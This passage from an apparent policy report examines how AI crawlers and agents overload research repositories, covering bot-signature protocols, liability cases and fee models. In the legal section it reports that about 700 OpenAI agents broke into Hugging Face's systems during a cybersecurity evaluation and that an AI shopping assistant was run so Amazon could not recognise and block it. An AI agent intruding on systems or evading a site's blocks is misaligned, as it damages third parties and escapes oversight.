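If a signature covers only the host's name, anyone who intercepts it can use it to request any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and operators can make a stolen signature less useful by signing the page's address too.

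Checking signatures also takes processor time, and a malicious client can make the host repeatedly send requests to other sites by naming a new key location in every request. The draft advises hosts to limit the size, duration and number of these key downloads. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests that a host that needs to respond quickly could answer a request before checking its signature. The host could then penalise the client's future requests, but it would already have done the work for the first one.

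### Status and adoption in late 2026

The IETF set up a working group for Web Bot Auth in October 2025. The group's charter, announced in IESG's *WG Action* (2025), lists web archives, search engines, AI training crawlers and AI agents among the clients the group should serve. The group planned to submit its main specifications for approval by April 2026, but on 1 September the protocol was still a working draft.

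The delay isn't surprising, since several engineers at a November meeting objected to the first documents and wanted the group to define the problem first (IETF, 2025). Another participant pointed out that anyone could publish somebody else's public key on their own website. The current draft deals with this by making the agent sign the key's location and telling hosts to treat the location and the key as a pair.

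Companies have started using the protocol without waiting for the standard. Cloudflare has accepted signatures since July 2025. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* names Vercel, Shopify and Visa as other early adopters. CHEQ, which sells bot detection, reports that OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests, that Amazon offers signing to customers who run agents on its cloud, and that Shopify gives signed agents higher rate limits. Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, says in *The new reality of automated traffic* that it is working with OpenAI and Amazon on the protocol.

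On 4 May 2026, Google published instructions for hosts, according to its documentation changelog. Google calls its own use of signatures experimental and signs only some requests from Google-Agent, which browses for users, so it tells hosts to keep checking IP addresses and user-agent strings as well. A repository that required signatures today would turn away some genuine Google-Agent requests.

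### A quota for each operator

Verified identity would let a host limit all of an operator's agents together. The server in the earlier example can carry 90 requests a second, 20 of them for readers. Seven operators sharing the other 70 could each have ten requests a second, whether they ran ten agents or 10,000. If an eighth arrived, the host could lower every quota to 8.75. Each operator would have to divide its quota among its agents, so it would have a reason to share pages between them. A host could also set the quotas in server time.

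Equal quotas for operators may be unfair to users, since one operator might serve a million people and another a single laboratory. A host could give larger quotas to operators with more users, or let busy operators use capacity that others leave unused. Another draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish their purpose and expected request rate in a standard format, which could help a host set quotas.

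Quotas work only if operators can't create extra identities. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon one key location and set up another, and say the protocol is meant for honest clients that want to be recognised. An operator with 10,000 key locations could claim 10,000 quotas. A host could make all unfamiliar operators share a small pool of, say, five requests a second until it knows more about them. An operator would then gain very little from new identities, but an honest newcomer would have to compete with everyone else in the pool.

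The bigger weakness is that clients can leave their requests unsigned. Readers' browsers don't sign requests, so a host that refused unsigned ones would turn away its readers. Meunier and Major say that a host can't tell from a missing signature whether the sender is a person, and the working group's charter doesn't cover distinguishing people from bots that don't sign.

Suppose readers send a server 20 requests a second, hidden crawlers send 180, and the server can answer only 90. If the host can't tell them apart and chooses which to answer at random, readers get only 45% of the pages they ask for, even if the host refuses every signed agent. The host still needs the other defences against hidden crawlers. Signatures let it apply those defences more strictly without blocking the archives and indexes that sign their requests, but strict checks will still block some readers.

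Research services should probably use signatures first to let known machines through. The working group is designing the protocol for websites that mainly serve people, and its charter excludes APIs, where research services already use keys.

### Limiting bots without naming them

Eric Rescorla, one of the engineers who objected at the November meeting, has since proposed a different system with Richard Barnes. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), they worry that sites will use verified names to shut out bots that act in the public interest. For example, an employer could block a program that checks job advertisements for discrimination, or a government could block one that tracks police activity.

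In their system, a bot first registers with an organisation called an *anchor*, which checks that it meets a published condition, such as that its operator is a registered company or has paid $100. The anchor then gives the bot a signed endorsement. When the bot visits a new site, it uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows it has a valid endorsement without revealing which one. The site then issues a credential that allows a certain number of requests.

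Each proof also includes a code derived from the endorsement, the site's name and the current time period. If the bot reuses the endorsement at the same site during that period, the code is the same, so the site can refuse a second credential. The code is different at another site, so it can't be used to link the bot's visits to the two sites. The first proof takes a lot of computing, but using the credential takes less, so the initial computing is spread over many requests.

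| | Web Bot Auth | Anonymous credentials |
|---|---|---|
| What the host learns | Where the operator publishes its key | Which anchor approved the bot |
| What the host can limit | All requests signed under that identity | Requests made with each credential |
| Can the host block one named bot? | Yes | No |
| Can the host trace misuse to an operator? | Often, if it knows who runs the site with the key | No |
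| Status | Draft in a working group, already in use | Early proposal without significant security analysis |

Anonymity is useful to visitors when a website might want to hide something from its critics. Research services have less reason to discriminate like this, and they often need to contact the operator of a faulty program, as PubMed's host does before it blocks an address. Anonymous credentials would prevent them from contacting the operator.

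Like any per-client limit, the proposal also doesn't cap the total load, and an operator can get more capacity by obtaining more endorsements. At $100 each, a thousand endorsements would cost $100,000, which would deter most operators but perhaps not a large AI company. Raising the price enough to deter such a company would make endorsements far too expensive for students.

### Gatekeepers and small researchers

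Cloudflare helped write the protocol, checks signatures for its customers and decides which signed agents it will recognise. Under the rules in Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, an agent must follow the company's own policy as well as sign its requests. Nemethi, in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts that signatures are useful but objects that this arrangement lets Cloudflare both judge agents and control their access to sites. Crawlbase points out that Cloudflare accepted its first signatures on the same day it began blocking AI crawlers by default and started a trial of charging them for access.

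The protocol doesn't require a gatekeeper. A host can download an operator's key and check the signature without Cloudflare, and an operator can publish its key on any website with an encrypted connection. But a repository with one part-time developer will probably let its filter company do the checking and accept that company's list. Anonymous credentials could also concentrate power, because Rescorla and Barnes want bots to need only a few credentials, which is easiest if there are only a few anchors. The IETF group has promised to avoid bottlenecks and to address the effects on the web's openness, but it can't stop hosts from choosing the most convenient supplier.

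Researchers with small projects could be at a disadvantage even if signing is free. A doctoral student who wants to download 5,000 abstracts would have to create keys, publish one and add signing to a script, which may take an afternoon with good software. Getting hosts to recognise the signature could take much longer, since a filter company has more reason to review Google's agent than a script that will run for a week. Signing would also make the student's reading easier to trace. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person can be used to track that person, and suggest keys that represent a role or an organisation.

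A university could publish keys for its researchers and ask hosts to recognise it as one operator. Libraries already negotiate access to journals for everyone on campus, so hosts would know whom to contact. But the researchers would share a quota, and the university would have to stop one badly written script from using it up.

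## Can the law hold operators responsible for overload?

A host that knows who runs a crawler or an agent can ask the operator to slow down, and can go to court if the operator refuses. The best-known precedent for a claim about load is a 2000 dispute between two auction websites over an ordinary crawler.

### Crawling as trespass

Bidder's Edge let shoppers search more than a hundred auction sites at once. About 69% of the items in its database were on eBay. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to search its site only when a shopper asked for something, which would have put less load on eBay's servers. Bidder's Edge wanted to crawl the site and build its own database to make its searches faster. When they couldn't agree on a licence, eBay blocked 169 IP addresses, and Bidder's Edge switched to rotating proxy servers. eBay then sued for *trespass to chattels*, an old legal claim against people who interfere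 with someone else's movable property.

In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2000), the Bidder's Edge crawler accounted for a small share of the load on eBay's servers. Both sides agreed that it sent about 100,000 requests a day, which was up to 1.53% of all requests by eBay's count and no more than 1.11% by Bidder's Edge's. eBay estimated its losses over ten months at $45,323 to $61,804. Judge Whyte found these estimates flawed because they assumed the crawler ran at its peak rate the whole time and charged Bidder's Edge a share of eBay's total costs. eBay hadn't shown that the crawler caused any extra cost or disruption.

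Whyte banned the crawler anyway, pending a trial. He reasoned that Bidder's Edge was using part of eBay's property without permission, and that eBay couldn't use that part itself. He also expected that if the court allowed one crawler, other auction search sites would start crawling too, possibly until eBay's customers could no longer get through. He wrote that California law "does not require eBay to wait for such a disaster".

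Bidder's Edge objected that anyone could visit the site. Whyte replied that eBay gave the public conditional access and explicitly told robots to stay out. He added that even if a crawler had permission to make single queries, it exceeded that permission by making them repeatedly. A repository that welcomes crawlers but publishes a rate limit could use this second argument.

The California Supreme Court set a stricter test in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six emails criticising the company to thousands of its staff. The emails didn't slow down Intel's computers, and Intel complained mainly about lost working time. The court ruled that an electronic message is a trespass only if it damages a computer system or impairs its functioning, or threatens to. Taking a little spare capacity probably isn't a trespass under this test. Whyte's worry about imitators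 could still count, since it concerns a threat of impairment.

Under either test, the University of North Carolina's library would have had a good case against the crawlers as a group, because they made its catalogue intermittently unavailable. A case against one small crawler would depend on how busy the server was. The table shows mean response times with and without a crawler that sends 1% of all requests, for the server modelled earlier, which can handle 100 requests a second.

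| Total requests per second | Response time with the crawler | Response time without it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 milliseconds | 19.8 milliseconds |
| 90 | 100 milliseconds | 92 milliseconds |
| 99 | 1 second | 0.5 seconds |

Nobody would notice the crawler on a half-empty server, but it accounts for about half the wait on a nearly full one. To show impairment, the host would therefore need records of its total load at the time, which many hosts don't keep. The operator could also reply that everyone else's traffic had filled the server.

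English law may not require proof of damage. *Trespass on the Web*, an article from the Society for Computers and Law, reports that prominent legal writers think unauthorised contact with someone's goods is enough for trespass, but there is little case law on the point.

### Terms of use and computer-intrusion law

A host can forbid heavy automated use in its terms and sue an operator that breaks them, if the operator agreed to them. In eBay v. Bidder's Edge, eBay's registered users had clicked "I Accept", but Judge Whyte wasn't sure that Bidder's Edge ever had, or that the terms banned robots when it began searching the site. An anonymous crawler can use an open repository without clicking to accept any terms. A host that issues API keys is in a stronger position because it can refuse a key to anyone who doesn't accept its terms. But if a student's agent gets out of control while using the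 student's key, the host's contract is with the student, not the company that built the agent.

In the United States, a host can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law. The host can sue someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it, if the losses reach $5,000 within a year. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concluded that copying pages open to everyone probably doesn't count as access without authorization. A repository without logins therefore has a weak claim, while the Environmental Data Initiative, whose API has required a login since July, would have a better one.

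Another part of the CFAA applies to people who intentionally damage a computer, and damage includes making it unavailable. That describes a deliberate attack fairly well, but a crawler's operator usually wants the pages, and an outage keeps the crawler from getting them.

### Copyright law and robots.txt

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and PCMag, claimed that OpenAI broke this rule when its crawler, GPTBot, ignored the publisher's robots.txt files. Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York dismissed the claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, since a crawler can read the page without a password or any other extra step. He also held that circumvention means something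 like decrypting a file or breaking into a system, which doesn't include disregarding a request.

Ziff Davis tried again with more detailed allegations about industry practice and what OpenAI understood robots.txt to mean. In another order that month, the Southern District of New York refused to let it add them.

Stein distinguished an earlier Pennsylvania case in which robots.txt did stop people from seeing pages, because the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine didn't display archived sites that had such a file. By the same logic, a login or a proof-of-work puzzle has a better chance of qualifying as an access control, because a client must do something to get past it.

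Copyright is poorly suited to claims about overload, because a crawler can take down a server by repeatedly fetching records that anyone may copy, such as Wikidata's facts and many openly licensed papers. Copyright law can even block other claims. Stein also dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself, because federal copyright law displaces state-law claims about the unauthorised use of works. Whyte had let eBay's trespass claim go ahead because it concerned the use of eBay's computers. A host that sues over load would therefore do better to base its claim on the use of its servers and leave out what the operator does with the papers.

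### When an agent acts for its user

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The case concerned the AI company Perplexity's browser, Comet, which runs on the user's computer and includes an AI assistant. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for its next step.

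Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents weren't allowed in Amazon's store. Perplexity did not give its assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. In March 2026, a trial court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against the assistant, but the Ninth Circuit soon put the injunction on hold.

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel vacated the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or an organisation, so the judges treated the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges decided that, on these facts, the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favour. The judges also worried that Amazon's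 reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

Amazon asked for a rehearing and argued that the decision had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. A software industry association supported Amazon, saying the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when operators are responsible for their agents' actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused a rehearing on 10 September, and the case is going back to the trial court, the trade site Everything-PR reported.

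The decision is narrower than these reactions suggest. The Ninth Circuit left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the area of law that includes trespass, and whether a company with more control over its agent might count as having gained access. It also said that Amazon could still set terms of service for its own users. Amazon's evidence of harm concerned a worse shopping experience and security risks, and the judges found it weak. A library whose catalogue had stopped responding would have more concrete evidence.

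For research services, responsibility depends largely on which computer sends the requests. A coding agent on a researcher's laptop works much like Comet, because the laptop contacts arXiv and the model's provider only sends instructions. By the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the researcher accesses arXiv. When a company's own servers fetch the pages, the company can't argue that it never contacted the host. If it runs the agents for its own tests, there is also no outside user to hold responsible.

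A lawsuit over one such test may help to clarify this. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that an advocacy group called LASST sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. The group asked for no money, only a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from other organisations' computers without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

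The Perplexity ruling also gives companies a reason to move their agents onto customers' devices. A host might then have to deal with thousands of users who each sent only a few requests.

### What Europe asks of AI companies

The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, as defined in RFC 9309, when they collect training data. Signatories also promise not to circumvent technical barriers such as paywalls, and to name a contact for complaints from copyright holders.

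The chapter treats robots.txt as a way for copyright holders to refuse the use of their works, and doesn't address load. RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, sets no limit on request speed. A company can therefore keep its promise to follow robots.txt and still request every permitted page as fast as it likes. The promise does help a host that uses robots.txt to disallow its search pages.

This commitment mostly doesn't apply to agents, because it covers data collection for models and not pages fetched to answer a person's question. Some companies haven't made it. In 2025, for example, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. When Chen and colleagues later tested its fetcher, they found no sign that it read robots.txt.

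Hosts in Europe that want compensation have to rely largely on their own country's general law. The European Commission withdrew a planned EU directive on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the European Parliament member Brando Benifei about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. They discussed the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build, supply and use an AI system.

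### Proposals to make developers pay

In the United States, several lawmakers want AI developers to pay for the harm their agents do to others, mainly because agents have broken into computer systems. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing on 30 September, "if you break it, you pay for it". His plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that covers civil and criminal liability for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

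Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing law offers some help. Hosts might sue for negligence or under product-liability law, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices. Criminal law is harder to apply because hacking offences often require proof of intent, a standard written for people. Ohm also recommended *strict liability* when an agent causes injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure, which means the developer would pay even if it had been careful. A preprint server probably wouldn't count as critical infrastructure.

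Other Republicans at the hearing worried more about falling behind China. Senator Joni Ernst said that China wouldn't pause if the United States did. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, but that experts doubt US law covers agents acting on their own. If they are right, those lawsuits may fail. Ohm expected "a lot of confusing case law" unless Congress wrote a clearer statute.

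A bill about hacking may do nothing for an overloaded repository, since an agent that requests too many public pages hasn't broken into anything. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It might well cover overload if it became law, since overload is usually unintended and a host is a third party. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

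### Could a host prove its case?

Under strict liability, a host would not have to prove carelessness or intent, but it would still need to show whose agents sent the requests and that those agents caused the outage. eBay had no trouble identifying Bidder's Edge, which displayed eBay's auctions on its own site and announced this in a press release. A company that trains a model on a repository's papers leaves no such public evidence.

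Even Wikimedia could say only that OpenAI's agents may have contributed to the outage in May. Greig reported that Wikimedia warned that many other web platforms lack the staff or funding for such investigations. Wikimedia also said that AI companies should, at a minimum, make their systems easy for non-profit hosts to identify.

A liability law could move some of the burden of proof to operators. If a host showed that an operator's agents had visited during an outage, the operator would have to produce records of what they requested and when. This seems fair to me, because an operator can record each agent's actions, while the host sees only requests from a changing list of addresses. Such a law wouldn't help against an operator that the host can't identify.

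### Fifty operators and one outage

Proof is even harder when many operators contribute to one outage. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second but receives 120, with 20 from readers and two from each of 50 operators. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's actions. If any one operator had sent no requests, the server would still have received 118 a second, so each of the 50 can truthfully say that the outage would have happened anyway.

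With only 40 operators, the total would be exactly 100, and each operator would be a cause because the queue would not have grown if that operator had stayed away. Adding ten more operators makes the outage worse, but under this test none of the 50 counts as a cause.

Courts can relax the usual test for causation when several people's actions combine to cause harm, as they have when several factories polluted one river. They would then have to decide who pays. If an outage cost $20,000 in staff time and the court divided that equally among 50 operators, each would owe $400, which isn't worth a lawsuit.

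A court could instead make one operator pay the whole $20,000 and leave it to recover the rest from the others. The host would sue the operator that is easiest to find, probably one that signs its requests with Web Bot Auth. This could discourage operators from identifying themselves. To avoid that, a law could protect operators that sign their requests and keep their agents' combined traffic within the host's published limits.

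An injunction against one operator wouldn't restore the service either, since it would remove only two of the 120 requests a second. Whyte's reasoning about imitators is more useful here because it lets a court stop one crawler to deter the rest. Deterrence works best on companies that follow court decisions, and less well on a crawler hidden behind home internet connections in several countries.

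### Hosts that cannot afford to sue

Few research services could afford a lawsuit like eBay's. The Northern District of California made the injunction conditional on eBay posting a $2 million bond, which would compensate Bidder's Edge if the injunction turned out to be wrong. That is about 30% of arXiv's annual spending. Judges can waive the bond, as the trial court did for Amazon, but a host would still have to pay lawyers and technical experts.

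Courts are also slow. eBay sued on 10 December 1999 and got its injunction more than five months later, on 24 May 2000. A swarm of bots usually leaves within an hour or two. A lawsuit can therefore do little about an outage in progress and is mainly useful against an operator that keeps coming back.

A public agency could help by adding up harms that are too small for separate lawsuits. If the FTC treated repeated overload as an unfair practice, it could investigate one operator's effect on hundreds of hosts and demand records that no host could get alone. The hosts would only have to report what happened. But the agency would have to be willing to spend time on overloaded library catalogues that it could otherwise spend on fraud and break-ins.

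Congress could also let hosts recover their legal costs and a fixed sum for each outage, without having to prove the exact loss. This would make small claims worthwhile and give large operators a reason to monitor their agents. But it would need an exemption for small users, because otherwise a student with one badly written script could owe as much for an outage as OpenAI would.

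## Who could pay for the capacity that agents use?

A lawsuit can recover the cost of an outage only afterward. A host could instead raise money beforehand, either from the operators that use its service or from a wider group, and spend it on servers that can carry the load. The main ways to do this differ in who pays and what stays free.

| Model | Who pays | What the charge is for | What stays free |
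|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per request | The operator of a crawler or agent | Each page or query | People's visits, and any crawler the host exempts |
| Contract | Companies with heavy use | Speed, fresh data and support | Ordinary use |
| Requester-pays copy | Whoever downloads it | Moving the data out of storage | The live service |
| Pooled funding | Libraries, governments or AI companies as a group | The host's running costs | Everything |

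A fee per request also gives operators a reason to send fewer requests. Pooled funding doesn't, so a host that relies on it still needs rate limits.

### Charging for each request

A server can ask for payment by replying with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". The code had been in the HTTP standard for many years without much use when Cloudflare adopted it in July 2025 for a service called pay per crawl. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) explains how the company bills crawlers on behalf of its customers' websites. A purchase at one cent, the sample price in Cloudflare's *Crawl pages*, goes like this:

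1. The operator registers its crawler and a payment account with Cloudflare. The website sets a price.
2. The crawler requests a page and signs the request with Web Bot Auth, so that nobody else can run up its bill.
3. Cloudflare replies with code 402 and the line `crawler-price: USD 0.01`.
4. The crawler repeats the request and adds `crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01`.
5. Cloudflare delivers the page with the line `crawler-charged: USD 0.01`. It later adds up the charges, bills the operator and pays the website.

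A crawler can avoid the extra request by including its maximum price in the first one. If the website's price is lower than this maximum, Cloudflare charges only the website's price.

This design suits newspapers better than research services. At launch, each website could set only one price for all its pages, so a cached page cost as much as a heavily filtered search. Cloudflare also charges only for successful replies. If Wikidata used the system, a query that ran for 60 seconds and then timed out would cost the client nothing, although few requests use more server time.

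One cent a page, or $10 per thousand pages, is far more than it usually costs to answer simple requests. Crossref expected to spend about $2 million on Amazon's cloud in 2026, mostly because of its API, according to its *Highlights of a very busy year*. The API now receives more than two billion calls a month. If it accounts for at least half of the bill, a thousand calls cost Crossref roughly four to eight cents. The one-cent price is only an example in Cloudflare's manual, but publishers are likely to base their prices on what their articles are worth, which is much more than the cost of serving them.

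There is plenty of evidence that websites ask crawlers for payment, but very little that they receive it. Something Inc., a web agency, cites Cloudflare's count of more than a billion 402 ("Payment Required") replies a day, but found no published figures on what they earn a mid-sized site. Many of these replies may be refusals, since a website can "charge" a crawler that has no Cloudflare account and so cannot pay. In *Content Independence Day, one year on* (July 2026), Cloudflare employees Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear counted more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. They wrote that licensing was still largely "bespoke" and gave no income figures for pay per crawl.

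Conroy's *Making AI search smarter* describes experiments Cloudflare is already running with "pay per use", in which an AI search company pays when a page appears in its results. Publishers have a good reason to prefer this to payment per crawl. Anthony Katsur, who heads the advertising standards group IAB Tech Lab, told Digiday that one crawl could feed 10,000 queries while the publisher got paid once.

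An overloaded host would rather serve one request than 10,000. Pay per use would also charge nothing when a crawler fetched the same page a thousand times and never used it. A more promising part of Cloudflare's plan for reducing load is to tell search companies which pages have changed. Conroy reports that more than half of the crawl traffic from well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed. Skipping those requests would save hosts money without anyone paying a fee.

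Pay per crawl requires an account with Cloudflare. The x402 protocol, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets a client pay without one. squirrelscan's *HTTP 402 for crawlers* explains that the server's 402 reply includes instructions for paying. The agent then repeats its request with a signed payment attached, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. An agent with a small budget could therefore pay a repository it had never visited. But the repository would have to accept digital currency, which a university's finance office might not allow.

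Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a format for publishing licensing terms and doesn't process payments. A line in robots.txt points to a file in which the website can ask for a fee per crawl, a fee each time a model uses a page in an answer, or a voluntary contribution. Crawlers can ignore this line as easily as the rest of robots.txt, so a host that wants the fee still has to block crawlers that don't agree to pay.

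Even a host that never charges could use code 402. PPC Land's *Cloudflare expands 402 payment protocol for AI crawler communication* reported in 2025 that websites could now write their own message in the 402 reply. Publishers use this message to offer licences, but a repository could use it to give the address of its free bulk copy.

### Contracts with heavy users

Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service of the Wikimedia Foundation, sells companies faster and more reliable access to articles that anyone can read for free. Customers can request the current version of an article, download a copy of each language's Wikipedia that is at most an hour old, or receive edits as they happen. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time, alongside Google and five smaller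 companies. MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines* pointed out that the announcement left out the financial terms.

According to its accounts, Wikimedia Enterprise had revenue of $8.3 million in the year to June 2025, up from $3.4 million a year earlier, and expenses of $4.4 million. It ended the year with 13 customers on its paid tier, an average of about $640,000 in revenue each, though some were on trial or paid in kind. Hosting cost $478,000, or 11% of expenses, and staff cost $2.1 million. A repository with one part-time developer would struggle to offer anything similar, even if it had willing customers.

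Wikimedia Enterprise brought in 4% of the Wikimedia Foundation's record revenue that fiscal year, according to The Signpost's *Wikimedia Foundation publishes its audit report for fiscal year 2024–2025* (2025). The Foundation has capped this share at 30% so that most of its money still comes from small donations. It also reviews paid-tier customers for human-rights risks.

Wikimedia Enterprise reports that its long-term contracts have reduced the burden of scraping on the public servers, but doesn't give a figure. The contracts would have done little for the Wikidata Query Service in May 2026, because none of the three feeds supports the kind of database query that overloaded it. OpenAI also wasn't on January's list of partners, though customers may choose to stay anonymous.

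OpenAlex sells smaller contracts and publishes the prices. These are the plans in OpenAlex's *Pricing Overview*:

| Plan | Price per year | API budget per day | Main extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free account | $0 | $1 | None |
| Member | $5,000 | $20 | Tools for managing an organisation's users |
| Member+ | $10,000 | $100 | Daily updates of the whole database |
| Partner | From $20,000 | $200 or more | Full technical support |

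A Member+ customer that used its whole budget would get $36,500 worth of requests a year for $10,000. Yet OpenAlex's *New Features and Usage-Based Pricing* says its prices follow its costs closely. Either the list prices include a wide margin, or OpenAlex expects members to leave most of their budgets unused. A company with thousands of agents might use its whole budget.

OpenAlex charges by the request because a search that returns ten results costs it about as much as one that returns 10,000. Clients therefore pay less if they ask for more results at once. A client can get all 694,000 works by Finnish authors in the database for 70 cents by requesting 100 at a time, but would pay about $69 to request them one at a time through the same kind of list. Full texts cost a cent each, and OpenAlex puts the price of downloading all 60 million at about $600,000.

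Crossref prices its Metadata Plus subscription by the size of the customer. The subscription includes a separate group of servers and monthly copies of the data. Listed fees range from $550 a year for the smallest organisations to $44,000 for those with more than $25 million in revenue or expenses. A large AI company would pay $44,000 a year however many requests it sent. Crossref has begun to study its subscribers' usage in case it decides to charge for that instead, and it will probably raise the fees.

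Publishers currently pay for most of Crossref's service. They need its identifiers for their articles, and the registration fees bring in about 60% of its revenue, according to Crossref's *Fee update*. Crossref has had a surplus every year since 2023 and will reduce these fees in January 2027, giving up about $760,000 that year. A free API that receives two billion calls a month can therefore be affordable if somebody else has a reason to pay. arXiv charges neither authors nor readers, so it has no equivalent group of paying users.

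### Copies that spare the live service

A bulk copy replaces many small requests with one large download. Suppose, with invented prices, that a host pays 20 cents per thousand live requests and $50 each time it delivers the whole collection. The copy is cheaper for the host if it replaces more than 250,000 requests. A company that reads most of the collection should therefore take the copy, while a student who wants 5,000 abstracts should use the live service, since those requests would cost the host $1.

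arXiv has moved even the delivery cost to the user. It keeps its papers in Amazon's cloud under an arrangement called *requester pays*, in which Amazon bills whoever downloads the files. The complete set was about 5.6 terabytes in March 2023 and was growing by roughly 100 gigabytes a month, so it should now be about 10 terabytes. At an assumed price of nine cents a gigabyte, all of it would cost about $900. Downloads put no load on arXiv's own servers, and anyone may use them.

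But requester pays can discourage the downloads that would help the host most. The operator would pay $900 for the download but can crawl the web pages for free, so it has a reason to keep crawling. The live site's rate limit weakens that reason. At one request every three seconds, a million papers take about 35 days to crawl, and $900 is a small price for an AI company to avoid the wait.

Amazon's copy of arXiv's papers can be expensive for a student. Stephen R (2026), in *Bulk PDF download for specific categories*, called it "cost-prohibitive" for an educational project on mathematics and economics papers. The copy also includes fields the project didn't need. If a fifth of the papers are relevant and they are spread through all the files, the student pays for five papers to get one. Brian Maltzan of arXiv replied that downloading the papers slowly from the website was fine, and pointed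 to a copy in Google's cloud that has no rate limit, so some students may not have to pay.

Copies also go out of date. OpenAlex updates its free copy once a month, so an agent looking for last week's papers won't find them there. In May 2026, a member of Anthropic's pretraining data team, which uses arXiv's paid copy, told arXiv that the source files of about 247,000 papers were out of date. arXiv's *Bulk Access Overview* therefore still recommends its crawling site for new papers and small selections. A heavy user can download the collection once and then request only the changes.

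Several operators can also share a crawl. Common Crawl, a non-profit, regularly copies a large part of the web and lets anyone download the result. If 50 companies used its copy of a repository, the repository would serve each page once instead of 50 times. However, a general crawl may miss pages deep inside a repository, and a host that blocks Common Crawl to keep its pages out of AI training also loses this reduction in load.

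### One host under three kinds of fee

All the numbers in this example are invented. A host has $500,000 a year and needs $400,000 for staff and storage, which leaves $100,000 for answering requests. A thousand requests cost it 20 cents. Its users are

- 50,000 people who each send 1,000 requests a year;
- 200 research groups that each send 500,000;
- 10 companies whose agents each send 100 million.

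Together they send 1.15 billion requests, which cost $230,000 to answer. The host could keep access free for everyone, charge each user 20 cents per thousand requests after the first million, or charge each company $15,000 a year for unlimited use.

| | Free access | Free allowance, then a fee | Flat membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of answering requests | $230,000 | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| Income from the ten companies | $0 | $198,000 | $150,000 |
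| Left from the host's $100,000 | −$130,000 | $68,000 | $20,000 |
| Left if the companies double their requests | −$330,000 | $68,000 | −$180,000 |

Under free access, the money for requests runs out in early June. A per-request fee and a flat membership both prevent this without charging people or research groups, but they differ in who pays when the companies' agents send more requests. The per-request fee equals the cost of answering a request, so the host pays only for the free requests, $32,000 a year, however many others it answers. With a flat membership, the host pays $200 for each extra million requests, and the company pays nothing more.

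Flat membership makes the bill predictable, which university libraries need, but it can be a bad deal for a moderate user. A research group that sent two million requests would owe $200 under the fee, while unlimited membership would cost it $15,000. The host could limit how much each membership covers, as OpenAlex does with its daily budgets.

The free allowance works only if the host can recognise each company. A company that spread its 100 million requests evenly over 100 free accounts would pay nothing. Any fee also gives operators a reason to pose as ordinary readers, so the paid service has to be noticeably better than scraping.

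A yearly total also doesn't show when the requests arrive. The 1.15 billion requests average about 36 a second, well below the modelled server's capacity of 100 a second. If most of them came in the same few hours, the server would fail even though the host had enough money for the year. The host could charge more at busy times and less at night. NCBI already asks users to run large jobs at night, and a discount would give an agent's operator a financial reason to do so.

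### Shared funds and who runs them

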